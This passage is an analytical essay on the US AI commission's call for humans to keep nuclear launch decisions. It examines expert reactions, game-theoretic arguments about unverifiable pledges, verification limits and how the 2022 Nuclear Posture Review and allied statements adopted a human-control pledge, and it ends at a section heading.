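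The commission clearly allows a warning classifier, which sorts sensor readings into real missiles and false alarms, and encourages its use in the footnote on early warning. It did not require a person to check the classifier's output before it reaches the president. If the classifier misclassifies a false alarm as a real missile and the president orders a launch in response, the launch does not break the promise to keep the decision in human hands.

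Strike-planning software proposes targets and weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* treats planning and monitoring the situation as separate functions, and the commission's footnote names only monitoring tasks. The commission's recommendation still permits planning software, because proposing a strike is not authorizing one. That would hold even if the software showed the president a single option and a countdown.

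The recommendation permits an automated relay that carries the president's order to the crews, because a human has already made the decision. But if an attack has destroyed the silos named in the order, and the software reassigns their targets to a submarine, the software has made part of the decision about how to use nuclear weapons. The commission did not say whether authorization covers such details. Its rule also doesn't cover a relay that sends a false launch order because of a fault, which codes and locks have to prevent.

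The recommendation does not forbid uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles, such as a torpedo like Russia's Poseidon. If the president orders an attack and the torpedo steers itself to the assigned target, a human has authorized the launch. The recommendation does forbid a torpedo that starts an attack on its own. It is unclear whether it forbids sending a torpedo on patrol with permission to strike if certain conditions arise. The chapter's general rule for autonomous weapons is least strict underwater, where there are few civilians, but a nuclear strike on a port could kill many.

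### Reactions in 2021

Four specialists discussed the nuclear recommendation on March 5, 2021, and all supported it, according to CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology called it a "no brainer", though she thought it might make sense to revisit the question in a few decades. She did not want AI systems "anywhere near" nuclear command, which goes well beyond what the commission proposed. Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research wanted the existing policy "said loud and said proud". Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, pointed out that the United States rarely says it won't do something, so this statement might give it leverage later, when other countries wanted things the US opposed. Paul Scharre, who moderated, considered the recommendation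 a "bare minimum". If rivals would not agree even to a nonbinding statement on this, he did not see how they would agree on anything harder.

Scharre also disclosed that he and Horowitz had consulted for the commission. Horowitz said the commissioners had asked for their views and then written "whatever they wanted". This connects the two men to the report more closely than its footnotes do, but neither claimed to have suggested the nuclear pledge.

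Most of the criticism was about the commission's rejection of a ban on autonomous weapons. Noel Sharkey, a spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told the BBC that the report was "shocking and frightening" and would lead to grave violations of international law. His colleague Mary Wareham had already told Dastin and Dave in January that the commission's focus on competing with China and Russia encouraged arms races. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, criticized the commission's membership. The Next Web's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021) quotes its complaint that the commission was full of technology companies wanting "a big chunk of the US defense budget". Members served in a personal capacity, but several of their employers had bid for Pentagon contracts. This is a good reason to read the chapter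 skeptically, but it does not show that any of the arguments against a treaty are wrong.

Sara Van Goozen, a political philosopher, addresses those arguments in Justice Everywhere's *What's the problem with killer robots?* She accepts that a ban would be hard to verify, but objects that the commission did little about the danger that war becomes too easy when governments risk machines instead of soldiers. She also recalls that in 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Iraq shot down a British jet, even though a human had to make the final launch decision. The crew relied on the system's information and had little time to question it. Van Goozen was writing about conventional weapons, but a president with a few minutes to respond to a computer-generated warning would be in much the same position.

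Others had no objection to the nuclear clause but thought it was too easy to agree on. An article in Just Security, written from the standpoint of the International Committee of the Red Cross, said that "almost everyone agrees" on excluding autonomous nuclear weapons and asked what other limits were needed. It favored strict limits on the types of autonomous weapons and on where armed forces use them, with humans able to supervise them and switch them off. EPIC, a privacy group that had sued the commission, complained in *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021) that the report contained no substantive limits on AI for Congress to enact. The nuclear recommendation set no such limit either, since it asked only for a statement of policy.

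Sean Howard, a political scientist at Cape Breton University, attacked the nuclear clause itself. In *Beware the Killer Robots* (Cape Breton Spectator, 2021), he agrees that it would be insane to remove the human, but finds three flaws in the commission's position. First, an AI-assisted conventional offensive, probably including cyberattacks, could look like the start of a nuclear war. He calls the commission blind to this, which is unfair, because it wanted the talks with Russia and China to cover how a conventional conflict might escalate rapidly. Second, he doubts that leaving the decision to one leader, possibly an unstable one, is much of a safeguard while weapons stand ready to launch on warning. This is a serious objection to the American system, but it would apply equally without AI. Third, false information from AI could shape a human's decision, or even create the crisis in which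 the human has to decide. This objection is the hardest to answer, because the pledge does not cover it.

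## The argument for a promise that cannot be checked

The commission made its case for the pledge in two paragraphs. Laid out step by step, the argument has five premises.

1. The United States already requires a human decision, so saying this in public gives up little.
2. The statement would show that the country uses military AI responsibly.
3. It would calm rivals who fear a surprise nuclear attack involving AI.
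4. It could encourage other nuclear powers to make the same pledge.
5. A government that is confident its rivals are not automating their launch decisions has less reason to automate its own.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded from these premises that joint pledges "could still be stabilizing" even though nobody could verify them. The first three premises would justify an American statement even if no other country copied it. Most of the argument depends on the fifth, which has to explain how a promise that inspectors cannot check might change what a rival builds.

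### A promise that gives up little

The commission's first premise implies that its statement would require little sacrifice, and later writers made this point more directly. Kahn (2022) argued in *Mending the “Broken Arrow”* that human control had been standard practice for decades, so the nuclear powers could put it in writing without conceding anything to an adversary. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) quotes Joe Wang, a former State Department and White House staffer, who expected any agreement with Beijing to be "low-hanging fruit". Sullivan (2026), President Biden's former national security adviser, granted in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that a pledge of human control may sound like low-hanging fruit, but wrote that there is no such thing with the Chinese government.

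A promise can be too easy to make. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* points out that once Washington had committed itself, it had nothing new to offer China in return for a matching pledge. Psychologists also describe a bias called reactive devaluation, in which people think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Both may have contributed to Beijing's caution in 2023. If so, the first premise weakens the fourth, because rivals have little reason to reciprocate a statement that requires the United States to give up nothing.

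A state that makes the pledge does give up the option of a Dead Hand. *AI and International Stability* (2021), the CNAS paper by Horowitz and Scharre that the commission cited, counts this as a drawback. The United States would lose little, since some of its submarines would probably survive a first strike. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Depp and Scharre would rather strengthen the forces that can survive an attack than risk relying on an algorithm.

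Depp and Scharre also want the United States to act as a "normative trendsetter", an idea that underlies the commission's second and fourth premises. As a precedent, they cite antisatellite weapons that scatter debris in orbit, which Washington has renounced while explaining the danger to other countries. It is hard to say how much such an example would influence Moscow or Beijing, and the commission itself expected their word on autonomous weapons to be worthless. The benefit at home is easier to see, and it would remain even if no other country made the pledge. Depp and Scharre note that an official policy also sends a signal inside the armed forces, so the engineers and officers who design a command system would know what not to build.

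The third premise is weaker than it looks. By pledging human authorization, the United States assures other governments that a software fault will not start an American attack. But a president could still order a surprise attack, and AI might make it more effective. On ChinaTalk, Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, imagined conventional weapons that loiter near an enemy's mobile missile launchers. The president might approve an option as a whole, and the weapons would then attack on their own. Such a strike would be consistent with the pledge, and China would have good reason to fear it.

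### Which game the nuclear powers are playing

The commission said its proposal responded to "a classic prisoner's dilemma". In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Here, defecting means delegating the launch decision to a machine. If the nuclear powers were in a prisoner's dilemma, a promise would change nothing, because each government would delegate whether or not it believed its rival's promise.

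The commission's own explanation instead describes an assurance game, because it makes the best choice depend on what the rival does. Each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will show restraint too. These invented payoffs show the difference. Higher numbers are better, and each row gives one state's payoffs.

| Situation | Both restrain | It delegates, rival restrains | Both delegate | It restrains, rival delegates |
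|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Assurance game with a strong fear of losing the leadership | 2 | 3 | 2 | −2 |

In the assurance game, let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. A state that restrains can expect 4*p*, since it gets 4 if the rival restrains and 0 otherwise. A state that delegates can expect 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above 2/3.

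Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to restrain itself or delegate, so *p* is 0.5. Restraint is then worth 2 and delegation 2.5, so the government delegates. If a promise raises *p* to 0.7, restraint is worth 2.8 and delegation 2.7, so it restrains itself. A promise that raised *p* from 0.2 to 0.5, or from 0.7 to 0.9, would not change the decision. An unverifiable pledge can therefore matter a great deal, but only to a government already close to the threshold.

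The threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to restrain alone. Robert Work, who became the commission's vice chair, once asked how the United States would respond if its competitors built machines that decided faster, even if they decided badly. The 2021 CNAS paper uses his question to show how competition might push armed forces to remove humans from decisions even when they would rather not. The payoff of 0 for restraining alone reflects that worry. If the payoff is 1, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If it is 2, the same as when both delegate, restraint is never the worse choice, so the government needs no promise from anyone.

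The United States may well be in that last position. A president who does not have to launch before enemy missiles land gains little from a machine's speed. Horowitz and Scharre argue that a state that wants strict human control for its own reasons can adopt limits without first verifying what others do. On this view, Washington needed no reassurance itself, and the pledge served mainly to reassure Moscow and Beijing. But CNAS's *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023) says that the US military feels no need for such weapons partly because it does not see other nuclear powers building them. It calls such commitments "time and circumstance dependent". If that is right, American restraint also depends on *p*, and Washington had its own reason to want matching pledges.

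The commission's label could turn out to be correct. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue that a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system will carry it out, because a leader who has given up control cannot easily back down. A government that wants to coerce its neighbors might value that credibility highly. If delegating against a restrained rival were worth 5 to it instead of 3, it would delegate whatever the rival did, so a promise from the rival would not stop it.

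However, such a government would have trouble hiding its machine behind a false promise of its own. A threat works only if the other side knows about it, so the government would have to publicize the machine and could hardly deny that it existed. Even then, the other side might not believe the threat. The 2021 CNAS paper, which Horowitz also co-wrote, expresses doubt that anyone would believe a state that claimed its machine would start a war and that no leader could stop it. A government that secretly automates retaliation for its own protection, as the Soviet Union did, is more likely to make the promise and break it.

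### Why a cheat would make the same promise

Even in an assurance game, a promise may not raise *p* at all. The game theorist Robert Aumann explained why in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). With the payoffs above, a government that secretly plans to delegate gets 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if its rival delegates, so it will promise restraint to encourage the rival to restrain. An honest government will make the same promise, because it gets 4 if the rival restrains and 0 if not. The rival therefore can't tell from the promise which kind of government made it, and *p* doesn't change.

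Economists call messages that are free to send and bind nobody "cheap talk". Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin set out two tests for such messages in *Cheap Talk* (1996). A message is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed wants to act as promised. The pledge passes this test, because keeping it brings 4 against a restrained rival and breaking it brings 3. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. The pledge fails this test, for the reason Aumann gave. Farrell and Rabin accepted that his argument had force but still suspected that talk would help players in such games cooperate, a judgment about behavior that experiments can test.

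*Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), by Russell Cooper and three colleagues, tested whether announcing intentions helps players coordinate. Volunteers chose between a safe option and one that paid more, but only if both players chose it. Without messages, pairs almost never reached the better outcome in the later rounds. About half reached it when one player could announce an intention beforehand, and about nine in ten did when both could. The higher rate with two announcements supports the commission's wish for matching pledges, since an American statement alone resembles an announcement by one player.

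But the safe option in that game paid the same whatever the other player did. A player who intended to play safe gained nothing by lying about it, so the experiment did not test the situation that worried Aumann. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton tested it in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001). They found that messages carried less information when players had a stake in what their partner chose, and that agreements were more fragile. The nuclear case is closer to theirs, but it also involves rival governments with a history of deceiving each other, and the stakes are far larger, so these percentages should not be read as forecasts.

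The promise can be useful even if some governments make it dishonestly. Suppose again that *p* starts at 0.5. Every government that means to restrain makes the promise, and so does a fraction *q* of those that mean to delegate. By Bayes' rule, hearing the promise changes *p* to 1/(1 + *q*). If all the governments that mean to delegate make it, *q* is 1 and *p* stays at 0.5, which is Aumann's result. If 43 percent of them do, *p* rises to 0.7 and the rival restrains. In this example, the promise leads the rival to restrain as long as fewer than half of the governments that mean to delegate are willing to make it.

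The difficulty of reversing a published doctrine might deter an American administration from breaking the pledge. If it wanted an automated system, it could revise the policy openly, which would alert its rivals, or build the system in secret and mislead Congress, its allies and many of its own officers. Keeping that secret would depend on the people who build and run the system, and outsiders learned much of what they know about Perimeter from former Soviet insiders. Depp and Scharre note that the Pentagon can always change its guidance, whereas a law would prevent a later administration from dropping the rule without Congress. A law would therefore make the pledge more convincing as well as more durable.

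Russia and China have no independent legislature or free press to make such a reversal embarrassing. The same public promise is therefore better evidence of intent when it comes from the United States than when it comes from Russia or China. This is a problem for the commission, which wanted promises from those two countries. Chinese representatives were reluctant to discuss a matching commitment before 2021, which is weak evidence that governments take such promises seriously, since China could have agreed at once if it had considered the promise meaningless. But the reluctance could also be explained by reactive devaluation, the tendency to discount a proposal because a rival made it.

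### A state that fears losing its leaders

The assurance game assumes that each government likes mutual restraint best. This may not be true of a government that fears decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders before they can order retaliation. The calculation can include this fear by subtracting an amount, *c*, from the value of every outcome in which the government restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* − *c* and delegation is still worth 2 + *p*, so the government restrains itself only if *p* is greater than (2 + *c*)/3.

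With a mild fear, where *c* is 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.83. Once *c* reaches 1, restraint is no longer the better choice even if the government is certain its rival will restrain itself. When *c* is 2, as in the last row of the table, a government facing a rival who is certain to restrain gets 3 by delegating and 2 by restraining.

The promise fails here because it can only change *p*. The United States can pledge that only a human would order an attack on Moscow, but the Kremlin fears an attack ordered by a human. ChinaTalk's advertised topics for its conversation with Vaddi and McGuire included why the United States doesn't need an automated chain of command "but Russia does". The commission conceded that an agreement was unlikely to help where leaders trust machines more than people. That concession fits this case at least as well, though it does not mention decapitation.

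War games suggest that the fear can take hold quickly. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes one in which players act as a cabinet during a nuclear crisis and learn that the enemy has a cyberweapon that may cut the president off from the nuclear forces. Some players gave officers at the missile sites the authority to launch. In many of the games, others wanted to automate the launch completely, which the researcher Jacquelyn Schneider found the most unsettling response. Players are not presidents, and they know that nobody will die. But these players wanted automation because they feared losing contact with their forces, and a rival's promise about its own launch procedure would not have removed that fear.

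Horowitz and Scharre anticipated that a state in this position might refuse to sign a pledge of human control, or sign it and cheat. Cheating did not worry them much. They reasoned in the 2021 CNAS paper that most states would sign only if the pledge already matched the way they made launch decisions, so the harm from a rival's cheating would be "relatively minimal". This reasoning makes signing look less risky, but it also makes the pledge look less useful. If the only governments that sign and keep the pledge are those that would have shown restraint anyway, it changes no one's behavior directly, though it could still help by informing a third government that is close to its threshold.

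Their paper also raises the more troubling possibility that a frightened state might keep its promise. Without automated retaliation, its leaders would have more reason to strike first, or to launch on an ambiguous warning before an attack could kill them. Perimeter's defenders said the system removed this pressure. The pledge lowers the risk that a machine starts a war by mistake, but for such a state it may raise the risk that a hurried human does. Which effect is larger depends on how reliable the machine is and how frightened the leaders are, and nobody outside those governments can measure either.

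Reducing *c* requires other measures, such as O'Brien's mobile command posts and letters to submarine captains. Acton's proposed pledge against hacking nuclear command systems might also help, because it addresses the fear of being cut off.

### What inspectors could see

Governments have a good record of checking older kinds of nuclear agreement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reviews half a century of these agreements. For each of three types of treaty, it finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system, although weaker predecessors failed badly. The paper offers qualified grounds for optimism about AI, which are strongest for agreements on developing AI with very large amounts of computing power. This does not help with launch decisions, since the Soviet Union built Perimeter with 1980s computers.

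According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), treaty monitors take physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, but no comparable method exists for AI. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Satellites that can count missile silos cannot show whether an officer or a program takes the last step before launch, and a government could replace one with the other without any visible construction.

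Inspectors would have to look inside the command system. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the openness needed to prove compliance may also reveal weaknesses the other side could exploit. This trade-off is especially severe for nuclear command. To prove that no program can order a launch, a government would have to show every route by which an order can travel, which would be extremely useful to an enemy planning a decapitation strike. Verification could therefore raise both *p* and *c*. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin concludes that verification would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections, and that international agreements to limit AI in nuclear forces are therefore unlikely.

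The current proposals are therefore only partial solutions. The operating records the commission suggested could show what a weapon had done, including whether a human had approved each step of an exercise. They would show much less about an automatic retaliation system, because it does nothing until it is needed.

Another approach is to regulate what outsiders can observe. In their 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre propose that nuclear powers agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers, submarines or other vehicles that can return to base. They knew of no state that deployed any at the time. Inspectors could look for the cockpit or living quarters that a crew needs. They could establish that people were aboard with the weapons, but not who or what had sent the launch order. Depp and Scharre want the United States to adopt this rule without waiting for others. They point out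 that in 2017 the US Army lost contact with a small drone in Arizona, and it flew more than 600 miles to Denver.

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals. A marking is only another kind of promise, since any state can paint its vehicles as it likes. They concede that states would need strong incentives to use the markings honestly.

Commercial AI may allow slightly more checking. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, began a project in 2026 to find measures that Washington and Beijing might both accept. It notes that much of the technology comes from private companies, so the standards and testing practices are partly public, and an agreement could refer to them more easily than to a classified program. Two governments might agree to test their warning software against the same published standard and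 exchange summaries of the results. The summaries would be evidence that the software was built carefully, but they would not show whether it was connected to the launch system.

The remaining proposals ask governments to examine themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has called on every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its safeguards against mistaken or unauthorized use, possibly through internal "fail-safe" reviews. A government can do this without negotiating or admitting inspectors. A review could reveal a way for software to trigger a launch that the country's leaders had not known was possible. Other governments would learn only what the reviewing state chose to publish. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* goes further and asks states to consider how they could reassure one another that AI will not determine decisions on nuclear use. They might,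 for example, brief each other on their launch procedures, or let visiting officers watch an exercise in which humans pass on the orders. A government could stage such an exercise, but it would have to train its officers to deceive the visitors, which is harder than putting a false sentence in a policy document.

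## From the report into the Nuclear Posture Review, 2021 to 2022

The commission got its public statement nearly twenty months after asking for one. On October 27, 2022, the Defense Department published a Nuclear Posture Review that included one sentence on keeping humans involved in nuclear decisions. That sentence covers more of the launch process than the commission had requested, but it does not mention AI. By then Britain had made a similar promise, and the United States, Britain and France had put nearly the same wording in a joint paper. The commission probably helped start this, although the evidence depends heavily on what one former official remembered in 2026.

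### How the review took shape

The Biden administration began the review in July 2021 and planned to publish it in January 2022, according to *The Biden Nuclear Posture Review* (Mount, 2022). Leonor Tomero, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, managed it at first. Senate Republicans and some civil servants thought her views were too progressive, and Pentagon leaders soon removed her, saying this was part of a larger reorganization. Melissa Dalton, an assistant secretary, then led the review with Richard Johnson, whose regular job was to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

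Tomero's critics worried about "sole purpose", the idea that nuclear weapons exist only to deter a nuclear attack or retaliate for one. Biden had campaigned on it. Some allies feared that sole purpose, or a promise of no first use, would leave them exposed to a devastating non-nuclear attack. Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded the nuclear forces, said the review should provide "validation, that we like the strategy we have". The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) largely provided it. The review rejected both sole purpose and no first use as too risky, though it kept sole purpose as a long-term goal.

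The other big argument was over the administration's decision to cancel a nuclear-armed cruise missile for ships and submarines, a program begun under Trump. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, complained at a symposium in December 2022 that the decision reportedly went against the advice of senior military leaders. His remarks appear in *Assessing the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (Trachtenberg 2023).

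Congress received a classified version of the review in March 2022. The public version came out seven months later, a delay probably caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. Payne cites a Washington Post report that the review's writers acknowledged they had not updated the text since March. If so, the sentence on human involvement was probably in the review by March, unless someone added it for the public version.

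Nobody seems to have fought over that sentence. Pranay Vaddi, the former arms control director at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that nuclear specialists generally wondered why they should discuss AI when they had so many other problems. Modernization programs were late and over budget, and officials disagreed about how many weapons the country needed. Chris McGuire, who was at the White House in mid-2021, remembers suggesting a pledge not to use AI for nuclear decisions. He recalls defense officials responding, "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" He says the idea slipped into the review almost because they had "bigger fish to fry".

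This is believable given what else was at stake. The pledge did not cancel any weapon or change the circumstances in which the United States might use nuclear weapons, so it gave allies nothing to worry about. Officials who wanted the review to confirm current strategy could say that the pledge did so. Those who wanted a smaller role for nuclear weapons were losing a much more important argument and had no reason to object to the pledge.

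### The wording, phrase by phrase

The Defense Department promised that "in all cases" a human would stay "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons. This promise resembles the one NSCAI requested but differs from it in almost every part.

| | Commission, March 2021 | Defense Department, October 2022 |
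|---|---|---|
| What the human does | Makes the decision | Is "in the loop" |
| What it says about machines | An "AI-enabled or autonomous system" may not decide | Nothing |
| Steps covered | Authorization | Critical actions in "informing and executing" the decision |
| Whose decision | "Humans" | The president |
| Kind of decision | To use nuclear weapons | To start or end their use |
| Exceptions | None stated | None, "in all cases" |
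| Other countries | Press Russia, China and the other nuclear powers to match it | No request in this sentence |

The words "informing and executing" make the biggest difference, because they extend the promise to much of the launch sequence, whereas the commission wanted a promise only for the president's decision. Elsewhere in the review, the US Department of Defense lists five functions of nuclear command and control. Three help to inform the president: detecting and assessing an attack, planning a response, and holding the conference with advisers. The other two are receiving and executing the president's orders, and managing and directing the forces.

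The commission's wording would let the warning classifier report directly to the president. The 2022 wording requires a person to be involved before that report arrives if classifying an attack counts as a "critical" action, as it presumably does. But the department did not define "critical", so it could argue that some smaller step, such as filtering out noise from a satellite image, needs no human involvement. After the president has decided, software that reassigns a destroyed missile's target would likewise need a person's involvement if the change is critical to carrying out the order.

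So the promise covers more steps, but it may require less of the people at each one. The commission wanted humans to make the decision, but a person can be in the loop while doing very little, for instance by approving every alert. Lin (2025) prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment", which he thinks put more emphasis on what the human should contribute. These phrases are vague too, but an officer who approves alerts without reading them would clearly meet neither standard.

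By naming the president, the department cleared up one of the commission's ambiguities, since "humans" could have included a junior officer in a bunker. But the new wording leaves a small gap, because it covers only informing and executing a president's decision. Read very literally, it would not apply to a machine that launched missiles without any such decision. Nobody is likely to defend an American Dead Hand on those grounds, because US policy reserves the decision for the president anyway. The department's version therefore leaves implicit a prohibition that the commission's version states explicitly.

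The commission's statement covered authorizing the use of nuclear weapons but did not mention stopping it. The department added this with good reason. According to the review, the United States would try to end a nuclear war "at the lowest level of damage possible", so a program that chose when to stop would in effect be choosing how much damage was enough.

The promise is less clear about decisions made between the start and end of a nuclear war, because "initiate" could refer to the first American nuclear strike or to every strike. McGuire told ChinaTalk that once nuclear weapons are flying, AI may well make many decisions, possibly some about further nuclear use, "but not the initial one". If he has the department's meaning right, the promise does not cover those later decisions. But the words "in all cases" suggest a stricter reading, in which every decision to use a nuclear weapon needs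 a human.

A related problem arises in Vaddi's scenario, where a president approves a whole attack option and leaves the strikes to autonomous weapons. He says no US nuclear delivery system can work this way today, but he can imagine planners wanting one that does in thirty years. The word "executing" implies that a person would have to take part after the president's decision, but that person might be a single officer who releases the whole group of weapons, with no further human decision about each target.

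The promise also covers only American behavior. Elsewhere in the review, the department listed "emerging technologies" among the subjects it wanted to discuss with China, but it did not ask China or Russia for a matching promise on launch decisions. American diplomats sought one separately.

### A promise about AI that never mentions AI

The sentence comes at the end of a paragraph on accidental or unauthorized nuclear use. Before it, the US Department of Defense describes existing safeguards. American land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert, and several layers of control guard against a mistaken launch. Various sensors would detect and assess an attack with high confidence. American nuclear forces can absorb a first strike, so the country does not depend on launching before enemy missiles land. The department expects that in the most plausible scenarios "there would be time for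 full deliberation".

These claims explain why the United States can keep people involved. They also fit another of Lin's conclusions, that nobody can judge the risks and benefits of AI in nuclear command without considering a country's forces, doctrine and priorities.

The review doesn't mention AI in this paragraph or anywhere else. The closest it comes is "advanced decision support technology", one of several improvements the department planned for nuclear command and control. The department wanted to give decision-makers better software while keeping people involved in the decisions, which is consistent with the commission's advice.

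Vaddi nevertheless describes the review as probably the first official US strategy document to go "into some detail" about AI and nuclear weapons. That's generous for a single sentence that doesn't mention AI. The sentence covers AI without naming it, along with automation that doesn't use AI, like Perimeter's. But the commission had wanted a clear public signal about AI, partly to reassure rivals, and a foreign reader who didn't know the history might have seen only another safeguard against accidents.

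### Britain and the three-power paper

The British government had been more explicit. On June 15, 2022, defense minister Quin (2022) announced the publication of Britain's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which included an assurance that Britain's nuclear weapons would always remain under human political control. Lord Coaker, another defense minister, said in 2025 that whatever use Britain made of AI in its strategic systems, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", as quoted in the UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*.

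"Political control" specifies who must remain in charge. In Britain that is the prime minister, who alone can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, as Coaker (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons*, told Parliament in the same answer. But the term specifies little about what people must do at each step. An automated warning system would be compatible with it if the prime minister made the final decision. The British assurance is therefore closer to the commission's idea than to the broader American sentence of October 2022.

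The British rule for other weapons was looser. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement released with the strategy, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person might supervise the weapon as it operates or only set its limits beforehand. The ministry's example is a ship whose defenses against hypersonic missiles may have to fire faster than a person can react. Like the commission, the British government accepted considerable automation in conventional war but made a separate promise about nuclear weapons.

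In its AI strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence also encouraged other nations to explain their approaches to military AI, and called public declarations "an important aid to understanding, scrutiny and dialogue". This is a more modest argument for declarations than the commission's, because a declaration can help governments talk to each other even if it does not persuade a rival to change its plans.

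On July 29, 2022, six weeks after the British strategy appeared, France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly pledged "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about the use of nuclear weapons. The pledge is in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), their working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This appears to be the first time Washington made the pledge in public, three months before it published the review.

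"Human control and involvement" sounds somewhat stronger than "in the loop", since control implies more than taking part. The joint text refers to decisions about nuclear employment in general, which avoids the problem with "initiate and terminate". It also refers to "sovereign decisions" instead of the president's, presumably because three governments with separate launch procedures had to sign it. It describes the commitment as "consistent with long-standing policy" and, like the Pentagon's text, does not mention AI.

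The overlap with the review is too close to be accidental. Both texts refer to actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions, and both contain a promise of procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". The officials who wrote them must have worked from a common draft or from each other's.

The wording probably originated in the review. The review's text was reportedly settled by March, and the joint version looks like an adaptation for several countries, with "leaders" in place of "the President". But the three allies could have agreed on the language earlier, in unpublished discussions, and the Pentagon could then have adapted it for the review.

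Vaddi recalls that the review came first and that Britain and France adopted versions of its promise "later that year". But Britain made the promise publicly in June, the three powers made it together in July, and the American review was not made public until October. Vaddi could still be right if he was counting from the classified version, which went to Congress in March.

The joint paper also went a little further toward the commission's international goal. The three governments listed human control among measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war and said they would work with others to find measures the conference could endorse. An August ministerial statement, published by the UK government, referred the other treaty members to the paper. But in both documents the three governments also condemned Russia's war in Ukraine and its nuclear threats, which made Moscow unlikely to agree.

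### Whether the commission caused it

The promise appeared where the commission had asked for a statement, in the next Nuclear Posture Review, which is some evidence of the commission's influence. However, the Defense Department did not credit the commission in the review and used hardly any of its wording. The commission could not have counted the promise among its successes, because it had dissolved a year before the review was published. Vaddi believes the promise was the first official policy of its kind among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes.

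McGuire made his suggestion a few months after the commission's report came out, and he mentions the two together. Later in the ChinaTalk conversation, he refers to his time "with the AI Commission", though he does not describe his job there. So someone who had been involved with the commission took its idea into the government at about the time the review was starting.

McGuire's account is good evidence, but he was recalling his own contribution five years later. It is more credible because it is not especially flattering. He does not claim that he convinced the Pentagon, only that people there were too busy to mind. Vaddi says instead that the review's drafters and the leaders who approved it "wanted to make sure" that it included language on AI. Both accounts could be partly true if different officials had different views, but McGuire's probably deserves more weight because Vaddi says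 McGuire was more involved at the time.

Even then, McGuire explains only how the subject came up. He remembers suggesting a statement that the United States would not use AI for nuclear decision-making. Someone else may have turned this into a promise about people "informing and executing" the president's decisions. That language resembles how nuclear command specialists divide up their work, so it may have come from inside the Pentagon, but there is no public record of who wrote it.

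The simplest alternative explanation is that the review described existing practice. People already took part at every stage of a launch, and an official listing safeguards against accidents could have included this one without reading the commission's report. This explains the content very well, but not why officials decided to publish it in 2022 when they had apparently seen no need to before. And if McGuire is right that his Pentagon colleagues found the idea strange, they were unlikely to have come up with it themselves.

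Another possibility is that outside experts influenced the review's sentence. Daryl Kimball, the executive director of the Arms Control Association, wrote in *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals* (2022) that he briefed the Pentagon's working group on the review in November 2021. A year before the briefing, his organization hosted the meeting at which experts asked the commission to support human control over all decisions involving nuclear weapons. The review's sentence is closer to that request than to the commission's narrower call. But Kimball does not say what he told the working group, and his analysis of the finished review does not mention the sentence.

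Some of the experts later went into government. Vaddi calls Michael Horowitz, who had consulted for the commission, a former colleague. Vaddi had co-written a model Nuclear Posture Review for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in January 2021. Mount cites it for its proposed limits on when the United States would use nuclear weapons, a different subject. Neither Vaddi nor McGuire connects Horowitz or the Carnegie model with the sentence. These careers show that people from think tanks could easily bring ideas into the administration, but McGuire is the only person known to have brought this one.

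Allied coordination probably affected how the promise became public more than it affected the promise's origin. McGuire dates his suggestion to mid-2021, about a year before the joint paper, and mentions no request from London or Paris. The British may have reached their position independently, since their strategy used different language and named AI directly.

The commission likely deserves credit for the idea of putting a statement in this review, but not much for the resulting sentence, which differs from its proposal in important ways. The allies might still have produced a similar statement in 2022 without McGuire's suggestion, but his account suggests that the people in charge of American nuclear policy were not planning one.

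### A muted reception

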